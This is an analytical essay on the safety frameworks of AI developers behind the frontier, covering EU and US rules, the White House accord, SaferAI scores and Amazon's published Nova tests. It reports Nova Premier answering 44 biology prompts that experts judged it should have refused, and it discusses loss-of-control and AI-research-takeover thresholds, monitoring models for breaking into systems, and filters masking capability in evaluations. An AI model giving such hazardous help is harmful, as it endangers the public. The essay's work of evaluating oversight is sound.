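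Under METR's draft, a developer defines levels of risk for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including at least one level that its models have not yet reached. In one example, a model reaches a level when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer runs quick tests each time effective computing power doubles during development. It fully assesses models before release and, for its most capable models, usually every six months afterwards. Outside evaluators receive versions with few safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

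The EU Code also sets stricter requirements for who manages risk and what resources they get. A provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe this division. The people given these responsibilities must also receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official can check a budget or a staff list without being an expert on biological weapons, so these duties are harder to meet just by writing a document.

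Cohere has signed the code, but these obligations would apply to it only for a model with systemic risk. Its current document may therefore be adequate for its current duties but leave it poorly prepared for the next ones.

### The White House accord

The American government still relies mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. NVIDIA was the only follower developer among these companies.

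According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the EU Code, but NVIDIA and Meta had not. A company's willingness to sign a voluntary agreement therefore seems to depend on who is asking as well as how seriously it takes the risk. NVIDIA needs the US government's permission to sell advanced chips in several countries, which may have made the accord harder to refuse.

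The signatories helped shape the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft before the meeting and that NVIDIA's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The one-page accord has no penalties or timetable. It leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law, so companies that signed may also have been shaping future rules.

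The accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. On paper, the accord requests more outside checking than most follower frameworks do.

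But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can choose its auditor and agree on what the auditor will examine. Without a shared standard, one audit might include tests of dangerous capabilities while another reviews meeting notes.

The accord became more concrete in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and that they stressed the need to develop audit standards.

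Outsiders could easily check whether NVIDIA has hired an auditor, just as they could check whether a company had published a framework before Paris. They would learn much more if NVIDIA published what the auditor examined and found. As in Seoul, the companies received the public praise first. This time, though, the White House has a continuing relationship with them and could ask for the audit reports at the next meeting.

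*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger, rather than the cheap and efficient substitute for regulation that earlier economists had taken them to be. The accord fits this description fairly well, since Trump continues to support rapid AI development. If companies believe binding federal rules are unlikely, they have less reason to make the voluntary system work.

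### Does enforcement reward a weaker framework?

Several of these laws punish a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, which gives it a reason to promise less and to word its promises vaguely. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and promises to have an outsider test each one before release. If it misses the deadline for one model in twenty, it can expect one violation every two years, with a fine under SB 53 of up to $1 million. A developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" would be very hard to catch in a violation.

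Supporters of the laws can reply that the minimum content requirements prevent this. A large developer in California cannot leave thresholds, safeguards or weight security out of its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also cannot make misleading claims about compliance, though statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

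The reply is only partly convincing for SB 53, because the law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company set the standard. A developer has to describe its approach to third-party testing, but the law sets no minimum number of tests. The developer also has to define thresholds, but it could set them so high that its models would never reach them. Officials can confirm that a framework covers every required topic and still have no clear ground for rejecting what it says.

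The EU Code gives regulators a better way to deal with weak frameworks. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice, and the Commission can question a company whose document falls short. Whether a framework meets that standard is open to dispute, but a vague promise can itself be a breach. A company gains much less by weakening its framework if the regulator judges it against an outside standard.

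Audits help only if they also check whether a company's tests could have detected a dangerous ability. This check would expose an empty framework, which would get a perfect result from an auditor who only confirmed that the company followed it. The Illinois audits and those under the White House accord will be useful to the extent that they include this check.

Anthropic's two documents suggest that a company can also reduce the problem by putting legal requirements in an enforceable framework and more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary one. That way, it does not risk a fine each time it promises more than the law requires. But it can also drop the voluntary promises more easily. In February 2026, two months after publishing the legal version, Anthropic weakened its voluntary commitment to pause development.

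A fine of $500,000 a year would not persuade Amazon to rewrite a framework that its managers believed in. Its lawyers would worry more about a public court case than about the fine, and they had reason to prefer vague wording long before SB 53. The law makes that preference somewhat stronger, but it also requires large developers to publish test results that they could previously keep private.

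## What the documents contain and what the companies did

Few laws yet require developers behind the frontier to publish safety test results, so outsiders have to judge these companies by their frameworks and whatever else they choose to release. The frameworks are easier to compare. The non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and later revised.

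### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI marked each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with security and safeguards, and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Companies scored higher for writing that they "will" do something than that they "may". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

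Among the twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. Most companies could therefore have promised a good deal more by copying what others had already written.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
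|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The six follower developers average about 16%, compared with 25% for the five companies that SaferAI counts as leading: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But G42 scored higher than three of those five, so a company's distance from the frontier explains only part of its score.

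Follower developers did best where they could borrow from ordinary corporate practice. Amazon scored 74% on protecting its models from theft, the highest of any company, because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI at 40% each. Microsoft also had the clearest account of which executives are responsible for risk, and Naver shared the top score for board oversight. The followers did much worse at analysing risk, because a security or legal department can't use existing policies to state how much danger the company would accept and how it would measure it.

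Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies developing weaker models may be able to make more ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. G42 fits that explanation well. It scored 90% on outside review for promising a yearly external audit, but no such audit had appeared a year later.

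### What the scores leave out

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, considered all the documents a company had published. The new study uses only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and would have had an advantage. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes the evidence that would show whether companies followed their frameworks. If two companies publish the same framework and only one tests its models, both get the same score.

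The scores also show whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company can earn marks for a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also took its standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed severe risks for decades. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises.

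Rankings depend a good deal on the method. SaferAI placed Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's lead over the other follower developers deserves particular caution.

Some scores are out of date. The revised study still covers the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Naver scored 90% on how often it would test its models, but it dropped its three-month schedule in July 2026 and would presumably score much lower now.

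The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known later rating, doesn't fill the gap because none of the nine companies it graded in July is among the six follower developers. The index also covers risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Its grades suggest that publishing a poor framework does little to raise a company's grade. For safety frameworks, xAI got a D and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) got a D-, although METR had found no framework from Zhipu as late as December 2025.

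### How companies treated an earlier promise

A company's record on older promises may be a better guide to its conduct than the wording of its new ones. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects including red-teaming, protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what models can do. Seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, signed in July. Eight more, including Cohere and NVIDIA, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

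*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each of the 16 companies on evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 83%, and Apple the fewest, 13%. Microsoft met 73%, Amazon 67%, NVIDIA 50% and Cohere 43%.

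The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%, although the September promise covered more models from trailing companies. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, which a trailing company might never build. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best one the company itself had already produced. Every new flagship model from Cohere would then be covered, even if it was far less powerful than OpenAI's. Eight months later, the hosts in Seoul went back to comparing each model with the most advanced ones.

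The September wording does not seem to have produced more safety work, or at least more public evidence of it. Wang and colleagues assessed every company by its flagship model, whichever text it had signed, and both groups had at least 15 months to publish something. Scores differed more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Its six members, including Amazon and Microsoft, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members are also mostly the largest or most advanced developers, so the forum itself may explain little of the difference.

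All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also served as good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every type of danger the White House listed. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cohere therefore had not given public evidence of tests that broad shortly before they published their frameworks.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them, including Cohere and NVIDIA, scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one fits its other figures. Each of the 16 companies was scored on three indicators, making 48 in total. Eleven companies met none and no company met all three, so the other five met at most ten of the 48, or 20.8%.

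A company that scores zero here may still have good security. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may reasonably keep its protections against theft secret. NVIDIA also has less to guard, because it lets anyone download the weights of its Nemotron models. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the commitments suited some signatories badly.

### Amazon publishes its tests

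Since the Paris deadline, Amazon has published two reports on tests of its models against the three capability thresholds in its framework. The thresholds cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with hacking, and AI that could take over AI research.

The first report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), covers what was then Amazon's most capable model. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 prompts about biology and had three experts score each answer. The model answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61%. The answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross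 the threshold for biological weapons, and Amazon judged the model safe to release.

A company that wanted a framework only for show would probably not have published that failure rate. But the report describes no change to the model in response, only a promise to test future models more rigorously.

Amazon's safety filters also made some of the results harder to interpret. In one hacking challenge, the model planned an attack, but a filter stopped it before it could write the final code. This shows that the filter worked, but not what the model could have done without it, which matters if somebody steals the weights. METR, which reviewed the tests on AI research, found that filters had also been on during some of those tests and recommended repeating them with the safeguards off.

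The second report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), describes a much larger study of weapons. Nemesys worked with nearly 800 participants and placed Nova 2.0 Lite below the threshold, but also found that the model gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring on the subject. The report doesn't give the size of the effect or show whether the new filters removed it, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

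A developer behind the frontier should measure its models before calling them harmless, because a model can trail the leaders and still outscore specialists on questions about dangerous work. Nova 2.0 Lite got 49% on ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, which is well below METR's reference scores for human experts and the older GPT-4o. But it got 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, where expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. Neither test shows that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon, and different test conditions can shift the scores.

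Amazon describes the outside reviews too generously. Its summary says external reviewers agreed the model was "safe for public release", but METR's statement, which Amazon prints in full, covers only the threshold for AI research and rests mainly on results that Amazon supplied. METR did receive further information that made a serious underestimate less likely. The report doesn't mention any repeat of the earlier tests with the safeguards off.

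Amazon has now run relevant tests and published results, which are two of the four marks of substance. Its framework also specifies which senior staff must be told about a result above a threshold, but outsiders don't know who approved these two models. They also don't know whether the thresholds would bind Amazon, because Amazon says no model has crossed one.

### What the other five would have to show

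None of the ratings shows whether the other five companies did similar work. SaferAI left out the documents that companies release with their models, Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before most of the frameworks existed, and the Future of Life Institute graded other developers. The five companies may have run tests, and their frameworks give customers and regulators specific things to ask for.

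Microsoft promises to publish relevant evaluations and a model's risk classification, and to test again at least every six months in case later improvements have made the model more dangerous. Someone could ask for both sets of results. But the framework's scope is so narrow that Microsoft could publish very little about a smaller MAI or Phi model without breaking its promise.

NVIDIA plans regular safety drills and interviews its engineers about early signs of danger. Both should leave records that an auditor could inspect. It calculates risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, though SaferAI found no clear link between this formula and particular attack scenarios. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophe. Tests before release matter even more for NVIDIA than for Amazon, because NVIDIA cannot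 take back a Nemotron model once people have downloaded the weights.

Cohere scored zero for the rigour of its capability tests but did unusually well at ranking harms by likelihood and severity. It decides whether to release a model by comparing it with earlier versions, so it could start by publishing that comparison. Naver's schedule of testing every three months was in place for about two years, long enough for about eight rounds. Naver could publish the results even though it no longer promises to continue the schedule.

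G42 promised its governance board a report on its models' capabilities at least every six months. Its 2025 public transparency report contained no test results on biological weapons or hacking. G42 had therefore told the public less about such tests than Amazon had, although G42's framework scored six points higher than Amazon's and was the highest-scoring among follower developers.

The table applies the four marks of substance to each company, with xAI added for comparison. "Not established" means none of the ratings shows whether the company met that mark.

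| Company | Tests | People responsible | Thresholds that bind decisions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Two models tested in three areas | Three senior roles receive reports | Yes on paper, but no model has crossed one | Yes |
| Microsoft | Promised every six months for models in scope | Senior executives | Promise to pause, for models in scope | Promised; not established |
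| NVIDIA | Not established | Risk teams with unspecified roles | No capability threshold | Not established |
| Cohere | Comparison with earlier versions promised | Chief scientist | No capability threshold | No measurements in the framework |
| Naver | Three-month schedule dropped in 2026 | Board of directors | No capability threshold in the 2024 version | Not established |
| G42 | Promised every six months | Governance board of four senior officers | Yes on paper | None on weapons or hacking in its 2025 report |
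| xAI | Hacking tests exist for Grok 4 | Some evidence of risk ownership | Draft capability thresholds removed | No model card when it released Grok 4 |

### How xAI's thresholds disappeared

xAI trains more capable models than the six follower developers, but it has been less consistent than Amazon. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. SaferAI, citing AI Lab Watch, reports that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. When xAI published its final framework in August, those thresholds were gone.

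The final version's numerical limit on answers about biology and chemistry would not have detected the hacking ability. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. In the draft, for example, it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the final version it "may notify" them.

xAI could reply that nobody should hold a company to a draft, and that it had learned the first thresholds were badly chosen. The revision also added accountability measures. But xAI did not explain the changes clearly. Anthropic, by contrast, published long arguments for dropping its promise to pause alone, which let critics judge its reasons even if they disliked the decision.

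The timing fits the payoff model's prediction that a company will reconsider a threshold once keeping it becomes burdensome, though one case can't establish that this was the reason. The case does show why a follower developer's thresholds are hard to judge while its models remain far below them.

### Which incentive fits the pattern

Amazon's and Microsoft's detailed security measures fit companies whose business customers check security before buying cloud services. G42's strong governance text fits a company that needed foreign governments to trust it. Cohere's low score makes sense if its customers seldom ask about severe risk.

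Amazon's tests are harder to explain this way, since few customers ask whether a model could help with a radiological attack. Both reports mention commitments made at what Amazon calls the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit, but by then Amazon had little left to gain from that summit. Amazon may have wanted to protect its brand. It may also have been preparing for regulation, since the first report appeared in July 2025, a month before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Or its researchers may simply have thought the tests were worth doing.

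The brand explanation fits NVIDIA less well, since it is one of the world's most valuable companies but scored below Amazon and Microsoft in both studies. Wealth alone doesn't seem to lead to a good framework or a good disclosure record. NVIDIA may care less about its models because it earns most of its income from chips, though Amazon, which scored higher, doesn't depend on its own models either.

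There are too few companies to separate these explanations. Large companies have more staff to write and test, more customers to lose and more contact with regulators, so the possible causes are correlated. A formula with one adjustable number for each of the five incentives and one for a shared baseline would have as many adjustable numbers as there are follower companies. It could match all six scores exactly even if SaferAI had picked them at random.

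Watching one company while a single incentive changes would be more informative. In August 2027 NVIDIA's older models lose their grace period under the EU AI Act. If NVIDIA then began to publish tests for severe risk while its size and business stayed much the same, regulation would be a likely cause. If Cohere's framework improved after a large customer demanded test results, that demand would probably be the reason. These comparisons would still be imperfect, because the science of testing and public concern about AI will change too.

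### Would more outside checking help?

Public ratings can penalize a company for publishing a vague document. SaferAI gives detailed reasons for each score, so a company can see exactly what it left out. A journalist can also easily report that the company came last. But a company could improve its score by adding promises it doesn't intend to keep.

The evidence that ratings change companies' behaviour is also weaker than it looks. SaferAI writes that companies often respond to public evaluation and cites four works. Two are about how a good reputation attracts employees, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraception among schoolchildren in Nigeria. Wang and colleagues give a better example, the Corporate Accountability Index, which has scored technology companies on users' rights since 2015. A later study based on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups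 found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information. Ratings may therefore work mostly by helping people who already want to pressure a company.

Raters could learn more by testing models themselves. Anyone can download Nemotron or Command A+ and run the public benchmarks that Amazon used, including a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. This would take much less work than a study with 800 people. It would also give NVIDIA and Cohere a reason to run the same tests before release, since a company would not want to learn about its own model from a critic, but it would not show whether they had done so.

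Someone has to inspect a company to find out what happened inside it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have hidden from their managers.

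Such reviews vary widely. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues consider, a large accounting firm reads material such as public documents and organisation charts. The company announces only that a review took place, and it doesn't delay any release to wait for the result. In the most comprehensive version, the accountants work with specialists, interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. They turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain releases until it complies in the most important areas.

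In the payoff model, doing the work is the better choice for the low-risk company once the chance of detection passes about 13%, and for the higher-risk company once it passes 40%. A yearly look at organisation charts that caught 10% of empty frameworks would give neither company enough reason to do the work, while interviews and test records that caught 70% would be enough for both. These detection rates are only illustrative, but they show how two companies could both truthfully announce an "independent review" and face quite different incentives.

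Companies have good reasons to hesitate before agreeing to the full version. A reviewer who sees security plans could leak them, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this risk by recording which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. Cost is a bigger problem for small developers, because legal advice and staff time don't shrink in proportion to the company. The expense would be harder for Cohere to bear than for Microsoft, though Cohere could still afford to have someone check the tests for a single release.

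A company with a bad framework can also pass a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this kind of review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough for the risk. Anthropic's promised outside reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures. Cohere could pass such a review just by following its rule of comparing each model with earlier versions.

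The reviewer also needs to be free to publish unwelcome findings. SaferAI gave all twelve companies a zero on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Amazon made some progress on its own. Its first report paraphrased METR's conclusions, and its second printed METR's statement. Readers learned from the statement that METR had relied mainly on Amazon's data, a limitation they could not have seen in Amazon's summary.
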